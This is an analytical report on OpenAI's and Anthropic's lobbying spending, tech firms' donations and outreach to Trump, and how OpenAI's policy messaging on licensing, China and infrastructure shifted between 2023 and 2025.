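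Both companies spent much more on lobbying after Trump took office. The figures below, in thousands of dollars, come from their quarterly reports. The OpenAI figures through the end of 2025 follow Ithildin's, which match the filings and press reports available for individual quarters.

| Quarter | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 340 | 100 |
| Q2 2024 | 480 | 150 |
| Q3 2024 | 430 | 220 |
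| Q4 2024 | 510 | 250 |
| Q1 2025 | 560 | 360 |
| Q2 2025 | 620 | 920 |
| Q3 2025 | 920 | 1,010 |
| Q4 2025 | 890 | 840 |
| Q1 2026 | 1,000 | 1,560 |
| Q2 2026 | 1,200 | nearly 2,000 |

Anthropic first outspent OpenAI on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, when Congress was debating a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Anthropic spent $3.13 million in 2025, and OpenAI spent $2.99 million. OpenAI briefly retook the lead at the end of the year, but Anthropic then moved ahead by a much wider margin.

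Anthropic's disputes with the government explain part of the increase in 2026, and they would have required more lobbyists whatever the company thought about China. In the first quarter, Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon over what the armed forces could do with its models, and it told Congress about military procurement and its "acceptable use policy", according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the company's models went offline while it negotiated. Its lobbyists met officials at the White House, Commerce and the Treasury in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

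Anthropic and OpenAI still spend less on lobbying than the largest technology firms. Meta spent about $13.1 million in the first half of 2026, more than twice as much as the two companies together. Washington lobbyists earned a record of almost $130 million from work related to AI in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Some of the growth in AI lobbying is probably just relabeling. Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, told Bloomberg Government that anyone who had been lobbying on technology policy had probably "rebranded" as an AI lobbyist.

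OpenAI has recruited from more experienced rivals. In April 2026 it hired lobbying and policy executives from Meta, TikTok and Google, as Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry’s All-Out Influence Approach* (2026) reported. In September it added three people to work on state policy, with ties to both parties. One was Jessica Schumer, a former Obama administration official who came from Amazon and whose father leads the Senate Democrats, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026).

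## How did AI companies prepare for a second Trump administration?

Besides hiring Republican lobbyists, some AI companies contacted Donald Trump before the election. OpenAI executives met him in June 2024 and asked for help building data centres to beat China. Executives from Google and Amazon got in touch shortly before the vote. Most of the companies' public efforts, including their million-dollar gifts to his inauguration, came after he had won. Anthropic gave him nothing, and its chief executive had endorsed his opponent.

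### What the companies had agreed with Biden

On 21 July 2023 Joe Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to test their systems before release, partly through outside experts. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights from theft, develop ways of marking AI-made content, and publish what their systems could and could not do. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) set no penalty for breaking these promises.

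Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 went further by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to share safety test results with the government (Defense One, 2024). Biden based this requirement mainly on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law (Covington, 2023). The order did not require companies to get permission before training or releasing a model. For open-weight models, it only required the Commerce Department to consult the public about the risks and benefits and report to the president (Federal Register, 2023).

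Anthropic and OpenAI went beyond the order on 29 August 2024, when they agreed to give the U.S. AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called the agreements the first of their kind. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that they were not legally binding. Republicans had already promised to repeal the order that led to the institute's creation, so the two companies were evidently not arranging everything around a Trump victory. But they risked little, because they could easily drop a voluntary agreement if the government changed.

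On 12 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Ruth Porat of Google attended a White House meeting on electricity, data centres and chip manufacturing, as CNBC (2024) reported. OpenAI had already raised much the same subjects with Trump.

### What Republicans promised

Trump began promising to cancel Biden's order soon after it appeared, according to Fortune (2024). The Republican Party included this promise in the platform it adopted on 15 July 2024, where it called the order "dangerous" and promised AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The platform's AI section is two sentences long and does not specify what rules, if any, would replace the order.

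Some of Trump's allies had a more detailed plan. The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024) described a draft executive order with a section titled "Make America First in AI". The order would have started a series of "Manhattan Projects" in military technology, ordered an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations", and created "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign adversaries. It would have given companies much more influence over the testing of their products than they had under Biden, who had assigned model testing to a government institute.

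Employees of the America First Policy Institute, a non-profit led by former Trump officials, had worked on the draft. The institute denied that the draft was an official position, and Trump's campaign said that only Trump or an authorised member of his staff could announce policy. The draft therefore indicated what people near Trump wanted, but it was not a plan. The Post expected the extra military spending to help Anduril, Palantir and Scale AI, which already worked for the Pentagon and whose executives, unlike those of OpenAI and Anthropic, had close ties to Republicans.

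A Trump victory also threatened the largest companies. Many Republicans believed that Google and Facebook censored conservatives. JD Vance, Trump's running mate, had praised Lina Khan, the Biden official leading the campaign against big technology companies (Axios, *Tech's billionaires warm to Trump*, 2024). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had suspended Trump from Facebook after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, and Trump later threatened him with life in prison if he tried to swing the 2024 election (Kahn, *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government*, 2026). Meta and Google therefore had reasons unrelated to AI or China to make peace with Trump.

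### Why some investors backed Trump

On 5 July 2024 Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024). They argued that bad government policy had become the greatest threat to start-ups, which they called "Little Tech", and that large companies use regulation to lock out smaller competitors. They also wanted the whole government to help American technology companies succeed abroad "against a hostile China and a regulation-crazed EU". They promised to back politicians of either party who supported start-ups.

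Eleven days later, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) endorsed Trump on their podcast, in the episode *Trump Vs. Biden*. They gave three reasons, according to *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (Hetzner, 2024). The first was a proposed 25 percent tax on unrealised gains for people worth more than $100 million, which Andreessen called "the final straw". Founders hold most of their wealth in company shares that are hard to sell, so he expected them to have to give up part of their company every year to pay the tax. The second was Biden's AI order, and the third was his administration's treatment of cryptocurrency, in which their firm had invested heavily.

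Andreessen warned that the AI order would create "an OPEC of AI", a cartel of companies large enough to comply with it. This was an exaggeration, because the order required developers of very large models to report test results, not to obtain a licence. But a start-up that hoped to train such a model could reasonably fear that stricter rules would follow. Andreessen also said that White House officials had threatened to classify whole areas of mathematics, though only the investors' side has given this account of the conversation.

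Andreessen thought Trump understood that the United States had to win the AI race with China and so could not hold its own companies back with regulation. But the tax was what had "tipped" Andreessen, so rivalry with China probably mattered less to his endorsement than the threat to his firm's business.

Andreessen gave more than $5 million to groups supporting Trump, according to *Big Tech Embraces Trump*, a report that draws on federal election records and was published by Public Citizen, an advocacy group critical of the industry. Horowitz gave $2.5 million to a pro-Trump political fund and later the same amount to one supporting Kamala Harris, who had replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate. David Sacks, another venture capitalist, hosted a fundraiser that brought in $12 million for Trump. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, spent about $290 million.

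These investors did not speak for all the companies they owned. Andreessen sat on Meta's board, and the firm had invested in OpenAI, whose leaders were then asking for more AI regulation.

### Contacts before the election

OpenAI began courting Trump in spring 2024 as part of its outreach to both parties, according to a Wall Street Journal account carried by To Vima. Executives decided to appeal to his past as a builder and his love of winners by presenting OpenAI as the leader in its field. In June they met him at a Las Vegas hotel and showed him Sora, an unreleased program that made video from text. They asked for government investment in AI infrastructure and relief from local rules and environmental reviews, presenting both as ways to beat China.

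A couple of days later Trump told the podcaster Logan Paul that the United States had to "take the lead over China" in AI and that environmental rules were holding back the electricity supply. OpenAI may well have influenced him, but others were making the same case. On Sacks's podcast, Trump said Silicon Valley "geniuses" had told him that AI needed more energy. The Journal wrote that the infrastructure build-out had become part of Trump's platform by July. The platform's AI section does not mention it, although Republicans did promise faster energy permits.

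Altman was an unlikely visitor to Trump's circle, since he had called Trump "an unprecedented threat to America" in 2016 and had given $200,000 to Biden's re-election campaign in 2023. But he thought the CHIPS Act's subsidies were far too small, and Biden's limits on chip exports had obstructed his plans for data centres in the Middle East. He endorsed neither candidate in 2024.

Other companies approached Trump later. Representatives of Amazon, Apple and Google contacted him as election day drew near, according to Public Citizen. Trump boasted that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had called to praise his campaign stop at a McDonald's. In late October Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and the owner of the Washington Post, stopped the newspaper from endorsing Harris. Executives of Blue Origin, his rocket company, met Trump within hours of the decision becoming public. An editor who resigned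 alleged that Bezos and Trump had traded favours, which Bezos denied.

Anthropic's leaders opposed Trump. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats* reports that Amodei, the chief executive, endorsed Harris and compared Trump to a "feudal warlord" in a Facebook post he later deleted. Such remarks could antagonize Trump, but Anthropic was partly prepared for a Republican victory because it had lobbyists with Republican experience.

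### From the election to the inauguration

On 6 November 2024, the day after the election, Altman wrote that it was "critically important" for the United States to keep its lead in AI "with democratic values" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Bezos, Pichai, Zuckerberg and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also congratulated Trump publicly. Zuckerberg and Pichai had not posted such a message for Biden in 2020.

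OpenAI worked through both Trump's friends and Washington's established experts. It hired Jeff Miller's lobbying firm within a week and also took on Chris LaCivita, an adviser to Trump's campaign. On 13 November Chris Lehane, its head of global policy, spoke about energy and data centres at CSIS, a Washington think tank (*Ensuring U.S. Leadership in AI*, 2024). The host hoped OpenAI and CSIS would study the subject together.

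Over the next two months, Zuckerberg, Bezos, Pichai and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin all visited Trump at Mar-a-Lago, his Florida club. Fast Company noted that many of the industry's gifts to the inauguration followed such meetings. Meta announced its donation on 12 December, and Altman announced his the next day, by which time Amazon had also said it would give. Google and Microsoft confirmed theirs in January, according to Quartz. Each of the five donors gave $1 million.

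The four companies had given much less to the two previous inaugurations, or nothing:

| Company | Trump, 2017 | Biden, 2021 | Trump, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $58,000 | about $276,000 | $1 million |
| Google | $285,000 | $285,000 | $1 million |
| Meta (then Facebook) | no cash | nothing | $1 million |
| Microsoft | $500,000 | $500,000 | $1 million |

The earlier figures come from Broadband Breakfast, Michigan Public's *Tech moguls Altman, Bezos and Zuckerberg donate to Trump's inauguration fund* (2024) and the Washington Examiner's *Microsoft donates $1 million to Trump inauguration*. Half of Microsoft's 2017 gift was in services. The 2025 figures may be too low for Amazon and Microsoft, which later told Congress they had given more than Trump's committee disclosed, according to NOTUS's *Major Corporations Reported Bigger Donations to Trump’s Inauguration Than His Committee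 Disclosed*.

Altman's million was his own money, as ABC News' *OpenAI's Altman will donate $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund* reported, although GZERO Media lists OpenAI itself among the donors. Kahn describes Meta's gift as Zuckerberg's own, but Meta had announced it as a company donation. Whether the money was personal or corporate is not very important, because both men ran companies that needed the new president's goodwill. Days before the inauguration, Tools for Humanity, a start-up Altman had co-founded, also gave $5 million to MAGA Inc., the main political fund supporting Trump, which brought the donations linked to Altman to $6 million.

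Anthropic did not contribute. In a March 2026 message to staff, Amodei listed "we haven't donated to Trump" among the reasons the administration disliked the company.

Meta made the most visible internal changes of any AI company. In early January 2025 it promoted Joel Kaplan, a Republican, to run global affairs, put Trump's friend Dana White on its board, and replaced its fact-checkers with notes written by users. Kaplan's promotion could have helped Meta on AI policy, while the end of fact-checking responded to an older complaint about censorship.

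Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an article that month with Matt Pottinger, Trump's former deputy national security adviser, urging tighter chip controls. But the company also recruited departing Biden officials, including Elizabeth Kelly, who had led the AI Safety Institute, and Ben Buchanan, who had helped design the diffusion rule. They were natural hires for a company that cared about testing and export controls, but Kahn argues that hiring them antagonised the people Anthropic now had to deal with.

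### OpenAI's problem with Musk

Altman's conflict with Musk made it difficult for him to approach Trump directly at Mar-a-Lago. The two men had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and later fought for control of it. In February 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, alleging that it had broken an agreement to put the public good ahead of profit. He withdrew the suit in June, filed it again in August and expanded it in November, according to another Wall Street Journal article in To Vima. Musk also ran a direct competitor to OpenAI, was Trump's largest donor and was constantly at Trump's side after the election.

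Unlike Google and Microsoft, OpenAI therefore faced the risk that a rival who called Altman "Swindly Sam" could shape federal contracts and AI rules, or persuade the president to refuse a meeting. The closest Altman got to Trump in those weeks was a meeting in Palm Beach with Howard Lutnick, the nominee for Commerce Secretary, who shouted at him for being a leftist.

Altman relied on other people Trump trusted. Kang and Metz's *How Altman sidestepped Musk to win over President Trump* names Doug Burgum, who became interior secretary; Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle; and Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank. Ellison and Son had a business interest in helping, because their companies were about to join OpenAI in building data centres. On 13 January OpenAI published an economic blueprint on AI and competition with China. Axios' *OpenAI's new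 "blueprint"* linked its timing to the change of government and to Musk's place in the new administration.

A few days before the inauguration, Altman told Trump in a 25-minute phone call that the industry would reach AGI during Trump's term, and that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had agreed to spend $100 billion on data centres to get there before China. At the ceremony on 20 January, Zuckerberg, Pichai and Musk sat near Trump while Altman watched from an overflow room. The next day Altman stood with Trump in the Roosevelt Room of the White House (photograph in Meyer, 2025, *Elon Musk fumes as Trump’s Stargate AI announcement elevates arch-rival Sam Altman*). Trump announced the venture, called Stargate, as the largest AI infrastructure project in history, and Altman told him, "We wouldn't be able to do this without you, Mr. President."

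The partners had been working on Stargate for months and timed the announcement so that Trump could take credit. They announced $500 billion over four years, with the Emirati fund MGX as another investor. Lazzaro (2025), in *Race to build more AI infrastructure dominates tech*, thought Stargate looked like existing deals and loose plans under a new name. Oracle had apparently been building at the announced Texas site for some time. According to NBC Philadelphia, Musk wrote that the partners "don't actually have the money" and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Altman said this was wrong. Trump dismissed the quarrel, saying that Musk hated one of the people in the deal.

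OpenAI could ask a president of either party for help with data centres. On 14 January 2025, in his last week in office, Biden signed an order opening federal sites to them and speeding up permits. Trump offered OpenAI a public platform and a visible sign that Musk could not keep Altman out. Musk could still obstruct OpenAI to some extent. In May, he complained so loudly about its data-centre deal in Abu Dhabi that the White House agreed to keep American officials away from the announcement.

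Kang and Metz interviewed more than a dozen people, and the Journal spoke to officials, executives, lobbyists and donors. Few of these sources are named, and some may have wanted to make Altman look like a skilled dealmaker. But the two newspapers agree on the main points, including the approach to Trump before the election.

### From industry into government

In December 2024 Trump chose Sacks as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks took the post as a special government employee, a part-time status with looser ethics rules. He said he had sold most of his AI investments, but Public Citizen cites a New York Times investigation that found he still held at least 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI.

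Michael Kratsios led technology policy for Trump's transition and then the White House science office. He had served in Trump's first administration and been an executive at Scale AI, one of the companies that stood to gain from the military projects in the July draft. Trump chose Jacob Helberg, the Palantir adviser on the U.S.-China commission, for a senior economic post at the State Department.

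All three came from venture capital or from companies that sold to AI developers or the armed forces, and none came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. In 2023 Sacks had accused the leading laboratories of seeking rules that only they could meet, and Vance told a Senate hearing in July 2024 that early regulation could "entrench the tech incumbents". The appointments gave OpenAI and Anthropic, which had spent 2023 asking for regulation, a strong reason to talk less about it. Competition with China was a safer subject, because Sacks and Vance could welcome it while remaining suspicious of the companies.

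Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January (CounselStack). Three days later he signed a short replacement that gave Sacks a part in reviewing everything agencies had done under the old order and in writing a new AI action plan (Federal Register, 2025). Eric Gastfriend, who runs the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the new order "a placeholder" in Fortune (2025). OpenAI and its competitors could now try to influence the action plan.

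### How unusual was it?

Large companies usually donate to inaugurations regardless of who wins, as Fortune (2017) noted after Trump's first. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all contributed to that one, and about a week after it all three spoke out against his ban on immigration from seven Muslim-majority countries. Microsoft had also given $1 million to Barack Obama's second inauguration, so its 2025 gift had a precedent. Such a donation shows that a company wants access, but it is little evidence that the company's views have changed.

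Trump's inaugural committee raised a record $239 million in 2025, up from $107 million in 2017, according to Al Arabiya's *Trump inauguration raised record $239 million* (2025). Technology companies and executives, excluding those in cryptocurrency, gave about $35 million of it, or 15 percent. Many companies had kept their distance from Trump in 2017, but this time companies advertised their gifts months before the law required disclosure, evidently so that he would notice.

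The antitrust case against Meta went ahead despite the company's money and Zuckerberg's efforts. Anthropic gave nothing and later had trouble with Trump's officials, but it also backed state AI laws they opposed and refused the Pentagon's contract terms, so it is hard to tell whether giving nothing contributed to the trouble.

In July 2025, Altman announced that he was no longer a Democrat but "politically homeless". Around the 2026 midterm elections he went back to raising money for Democrats, with plans to host an event for Senator Mark Warner, according to The Information.

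## Did OpenAI say different things to different audiences?

In May 2023, Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee to consider licensing the most powerful AI models. Two years later, with Republicans in control of the Senate, he told another committee that requiring government approval of models in advance would be "disastrous", as Tech Brew (2025) reported. This was the biggest change in OpenAI's message. The company was already arguing under Joe Biden that democracies had to develop advanced AI before autocracies did. Of its four main policy papers from these years, the one that mentions China most often relative to its length came out before the 2024 election.

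### A test for adaptation

Audience adaptation is a change of message that depends on the listeners or the party in power rather than the facts. Finding it requires comparing what the same speaker says to different audiences. The differences fall into four grades, from mildest to most serious.

A company changes only its emphasis when it keeps the same views but spends more time on the ones its listeners care about, such as jobs when speaking in Ohio and spies when speaking at the Pentagon. It changes its policy request when it asks the government for something different. It changes its factual claims when it describes the world differently, for instance by telling one audience that China is a year behind and another that China has caught up. Two statements contradict each other outright if they cannot both be right unless something relevant has happened in between.

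Changes of emphasis are weak evidence, because honest people also choose their subjects to suit their listeners. The other three grades matter more, particularly when little time has passed and nobody has learned anything new. Some of the new language may also come from a change of speaker, since Altman did most of the talking in 2023 and Chris Lehane presented the later papers.

### Senators and scientists in 2023

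Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the hearing on 16 May 2023, and Josh Hawley was the senior Republican. Several senators regretted how little Congress had done about social media. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) called regulation essential and suggested licences or registration for models above a certain level of capability, with safety tests before release. He also wanted governments to consider licensing on a global scale. He described the technology itself as the danger, and his written testimony did not name China.

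Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked each witness for specific rules. Altman proposed an agency that could grant and revoke licences, tests for dangerous abilities such as a model copying itself and escaping, and audits by independent experts, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). When Peter Welch, a Democrat, compared an AI licence to the licence for a nuclear reactor, Altman called it "a great analogy". Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation.

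Altman did limit his request for licensing. He told Mazie Hirono that licences were for the approach to AGI, not for what models could do in 2023, and he told Jon Ossoff that the rules should exempt small companies and open-source developers.

OpenAI later cited competition with China to argue against regulation, but Altman had already raised it in 2023 as a caveat to his argument for regulation. In his opening statement, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, he said American leadership was "critical" because powerful AI had to be developed with democratic values in mind. When Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency, Altman first said that it might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress".

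On 10 June, less than four weeks after the hearing, Altman spoke by video to a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. He said the stakes for global cooperation had "never been higher" (The Japan Times, 2023). He also said that China had some of the best AI talent in the world, and that solving alignment, the problem of making advanced AI systems do what people intend, required the best minds from around the world (Zheng, *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman calls on China to help shape AI safety*). The Global Times (2023), a Chinese state newspaper, stressed the significant role he saw for China.

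This speech differed only in emphasis from what Altman had told the Senate. He had asked the senators for international controls too, and had cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, as a precedent. Goldman Sachs' *OpenAI co-founder says international cooperation is needed as we move toward ‘superintelligence’* (2023) shows that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had also argued for international cooperation at a San Francisco conference in May, so OpenAI did not make this argument only in Beijing. Twelve days after the Beijing speech, Altman (2023) told the senators in writing, in *Questions for the Record*, that he still supported registration, disclosure and licensing for future models. His compliment to Chinese researchers suited the audience, but it was also true. News reports carried only extracts from the speech, so they are better evidence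 of what he said than of what he left out.

### "No third option" under Biden

By the summer of 2024, Altman was warning of a different threat. In *Who will control the future of AI?* (2024), published in The Washington Post on 25 July, he described a choice between AI spread by the United States and its allies and an authoritarian AI that hostile governments would use to "cement and expand their power". He wrote that there was "no third option". According to *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024), authoritarian governments with a lead in AI could force companies to hand over user data and could build new cyberweapons.

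Altman asked for four things: better security for American AI companies, far more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international bodies to set norms. He did not ask for licences. He brought up the IAEA, which sends inspectors into nuclear plants, but this time as something he had "spoken in the past about". He also named a second possible model, ICANN, which coordinates names and addresses on the internet and does not limit what anyone builds. In Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, he called for a coalition led by the United States and promised to "proudly work with whoever is the next president".

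The race with China had replaced licensing as Altman's central message more than three months before the election. Trump's victory therefore cannot explain the change, although OpenAI had met him in June and knew he might win. The Biden administration was still interested in safety and signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that August.

In September OpenAI gave government officials *Infrastructure is Destiny* (2024), a paper on the economic benefits of building data centres. It reused whole sentences from Altman's July article, with one edit. Altman had written that "nations or movements that don't share our values" might use AI to entrench their power, and the paper changed this to "China and other nations that don't share our values". Altman had named China in his next paragraph, so OpenAI had not changed its view, but it had moved the country's name to where a busy official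 would see it.

Most of the paper was about jobs. OpenAI imagined a $100 billion data-centre campus with two million AI processors, five gigawatts of electricity demand and 14,000 construction workers. It estimated the effect on employment and growth in 12 states. It expected construction in Texas to create or support about 44,000 jobs, including those at suppliers and in shops where the workers spent their wages. The 12 states included all seven main battlegrounds in the presidential election: Arizona, Georgia, Michigan, Nevada, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Some of these are sensible places for a data centre, but someone at OpenAI very probably noticed the overlap.

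OpenAI used language that would have pleased Biden's officials. It called the stakes "New Deal-sized", a reference to Franklin Roosevelt's public works, praised Biden's CHIPS Act as a strong first step, and promised a "cleaner" electricity grid. It didn't mention testing, licences or the dangers of its own technology.

### Eight days after the election

Lehane presented an "Infrastructure Blueprint for the US" in his CSIS speech on 13 November 2024, after Trump had won the election. For the blueprint, OpenAI (2024) reworked several passages from September. It dropped the "New Deal" and wrote that AI would "revitalize the American Dream". It also changed its description of the grid from "cleaner" to modernised, with nuclear power.

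The blueprint's substance was much less partisan than these edits. OpenAI held up the Tennessee Valley Authority, a New Deal agency, as a model. It wanted faster permits for solar and wind farms, and complained that roughly 700 gigawatts of solar power and more than 200 of wind were waiting to connect to the grid. An audience member asked Lehane whether the green energy movement would slow AI down. He could easily have sided with the incoming administration, but he answered that AI would clearly need wind and solar, according to the CSIS transcript.

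OpenAI made five requests in the blueprint:

- special zones with quicker permits for AI infrastructure
- a national law to build power lines, fibre connections and gas pipelines
- government "backstops", such as promises to buy energy, which would make private investment less risky
- a compact with neighbouring countries and allies on capital, supplies and talent
- use of the Navy's experience with small nuclear reactors

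In his speech, Lehane called the first of these "AI opportunity zones", but the blueprint's term is "AI Economic Zones". Opportunity Zones were a tax break for poor areas, introduced in Trump's first term. Lehane may have misspoken, but four months later OpenAI named Trump's programme and proposed building on it.

When a Politico reporter asked Lehane whom OpenAI was talking to on Trump's team, he said that he and his colleagues had spent time with people from both parties, including some in the president-elect's circle. He added that both candidates had wanted America to win on AI, which was a fair description of the campaign. OpenAI probably wrote most of the blueprint before it knew who had won, since eight days is a short time to develop five proposals, though an opening paragraph is much quicker to change. The November edits are therefore a fairly small change of emphasis.

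### From licences to voluntary tests

OpenAI published its Economic Blueprint on 13 January 2025, a week before the inauguration, for both federal and state officials. Lehane told Albergotti (2025), in *OpenAI outlines how the US could lead the global AI race*, that he wanted to move AI policy towards excitement and national ambition. In its announcement, OpenAI (2025) called AI "a race America can and must win". It said Britain's car industry suffered after an 1865 law made someone walk in front of each car with a red flag, while American officials built roads and cleared the way. Twenty months earlier, Altman had accepted a nuclear reactor as the right comparison for advanced AI. That comparison will make readers want licences, unlike the red-flag story.

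OpenAI's proposals had changed along with the comparison. *AI in America* (2025) asked for a "defined, voluntary pathway" through which developers could test their models with the government's national security experts. In return, federal law would exempt those developers from state rules on the same risks. A company that declined the tests would lose only the exemption, whereas Altman's 2023 proposal would have barred companies from releasing models that failed testing. OpenAI still wanted some safety measures, including protections for children, labels on AI-made images and sound, and an American-led coalition to develop shared safety standards abroad.

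On 13 March 2025 OpenAI answered the White House's call for ideas for Trump's AI Action Plan. The submission, signed by Lehane (2025), opens with a quotation from Trump's January order and soon quotes Vice President JD Vance. Lehane presented the Chinese Communist Party as a threat, described it as determined to overtake America by 2030, and cited DeepSeek's new R1 model as evidence. He called DeepSeek state-controlled and warned that Beijing could force it to manipulate its models.

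Lehane described the proposals as "freedom-focused". He called exempting AI companies from state laws the "freedom to innovate" and letting them train on copyrighted work the "freedom to learn". OpenAI made much the same copyright request in its January and March papers, but in March it presented the request as a matter of national security. In January it had written that AI should be able to learn from public information "just like humans do". In March Lehane wrote that if Chinese developers had unlimited data and American companies lost their legal right to use copyrighted material, "the race for AI is effectively over".

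Some of the submission cannot have been flattery. Lehane asked the government to keep the three-tier structure of Biden's AI diffusion rule, with more countries in the top tier and no national limits on computing power, but Trump's officials dropped the rule two months later. Lehane also repeated the request for faster permits for wind farms, which Trump disliked. He asked the government to use the Defense Production Act to move turbines and transformers for data centres to the front of suppliers' queues. The U.S.-China commission had asked for similar powers in its call for a Manhattan Project.

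OpenAI had reversed itself on licensing, though. In 2023 Altman had argued that licences would be needed as the industry approached AGI. Lehane instead suggested "reimagining" the government's AI Safety Institute as a single "front door" for companies, on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". He also wrote on his first page that America's AI sector "approaches artificial general intelligence", so by Altman's reasoning the case for licences had become stronger since 2023.

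Altman completed the reversal at the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025, when he said that requiring approval for powerful models would be disastrous. In 2023 he had said Congress should consider requiring it. Tech Policy Press noted that some industry leaders had markedly shifted their posture since 2023, and Fortune (2025) described the senators as largely friendly and deferential. Altman's two positions can both be right only if something important changed in between. The best candidate is DeepSeek, because a delay does more harm when a competitor is close behind. But in 2023 Altman had already considered the risk of falling behind China and still wanted licences. He may sincerely have come to weigh the two dangers differently. If so, he put the new view most strongly after people who already held it had taken over the government.

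### What the words add up to

Word counts are a crude check on these impressions. The table shows mentions per 1,000 words in OpenAI's four policy papers, with total mentions in brackets. The March submission, for example, mentions China 36 times in about 5,410 words, or 6.7 times per 1,000.

| Words | September 2024 | November 2024 | January 2025 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length counted | about 1,390 | about 1,280 | about 2,750 | about 5,410 |
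| China, Chinese, PRC, CCP | 7.9 (11) | 5.5 (7) | 2.5 (7) | 6.7 (36) |
| Democracy, democratic | 1.4 (2) | 0.8 (1) | 2.2 (6) | 4.3 (23) |
| Safe, safely, safety | 0 | 0 | 1.8 (5) | 1.1 (6) |
| Clean, solar, wind, sustainable | 0.7 (1) | 3.9 (5) | 1.1 (3) | 0.4 (2) |
| Job, jobs | 5.8 (8) | 2.3 (3) | 0.7 (2) | 0.4 (2) |
| Freedom | 0 | 0 | 1.5 (4) | 3.9 (21) |

These hand counts leave out footnotes, the September paper's state-by-state figures and methodology, the January foreword, and the description of the company at the end of each paper. "Chinese Communist Party (CCP)" counts as two mentions. The safety count excludes "Safe" in the name of a Chinese city-technology programme, which would have raised the September figure from zero to one. With numbers this small, a single word can change a rate noticeably.

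The China row falls twice after September and then recovers, without reaching the September level. If OpenAI had started talking about China to please Trump, the row would rise after the election. Even the September peak depends on a one-page fact sheet about Chinese AI, which contains eight of that month's eleven mentions. DeepSeek's R1, which came out between the January and March papers, is the obvious cause of the increase between them.

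The clean-energy figure is highest just after Trump's victory, which doesn't fit a simple explanation based on his win. It drops afterwards, but the numbers are tiny. The jobs figures fall steadily because only the September paper was a study of jobs.

OpenAI's use of the word "freedom" fits the change of president best. OpenAI did not use the word in the September and November papers but used it 21 times in March, in a document that quotes Vance's hope that AI will make people "more free". "Democratic" also became much more common. Lehane had already spoken at CSIS of AI "built for freedom", so the idea was not new in March, but he had never emphasized it so much.

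The safety row is misleading on its own. OpenAI mentioned safety more often under Trump than in the two 2024 papers, which were about infrastructure and barely touched on regulation. None of the eleven mentions under Trump, five in January and six in March, refers to people losing control of an AI system, the kind of danger Altman had in mind in 2023 when he proposed testing whether a model could copy itself. Two of the January mentions concern children, and one of the March mentions is the name of the AI Safety Institute. The dangers Lehane named in March were mostly cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and espionage.

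A word count also doesn't account for the papers' different purposes. One was an economic study, two were lists of proposals, and the last answered a particular office's request. The count is most useful for checking claims about tone, and it contradicts the most obvious one, that OpenAI talked more about China because Trump had won.

### The $175 billion

The figure $175 billion appears in all but the last of these papers. In September OpenAI wrote that this was the estimated amount of "global infrastructure funds" waiting to be invested. It said the money would go to Chinese-backed projects if it did not go to American-backed ones, and that there was "no third option". Altman had used that phrase in July about the kind of world people would live in. It is much less plausible as a description of where fund managers can put their money.

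According to a footnote in the September paper, the number is a sum over infrastructure funds that invest in energy, renewable energy, telecommunications and utilities. The footnote doesn't limit the total to AI. A manager of such a fund had more than two options, and could build a wind farm in Spain, put up phone masts in Brazil, or wait.

OpenAI's description of the money then drifted:

| Date | How OpenAI described the money |
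|---|---|
| September 2024 | $175 billion in global infrastructure funds, waiting for investors to commit it |
| November 2024 (Lehane's speech) | about $175 billion of "dry powder", or uninvested capital, looking for AI infrastructure |
| January 2025 | $175 billion in global funds "awaiting investment in AI projects" |
| March 2025 | "hundreds of billions of dollars" waiting to go into AI infrastructure |

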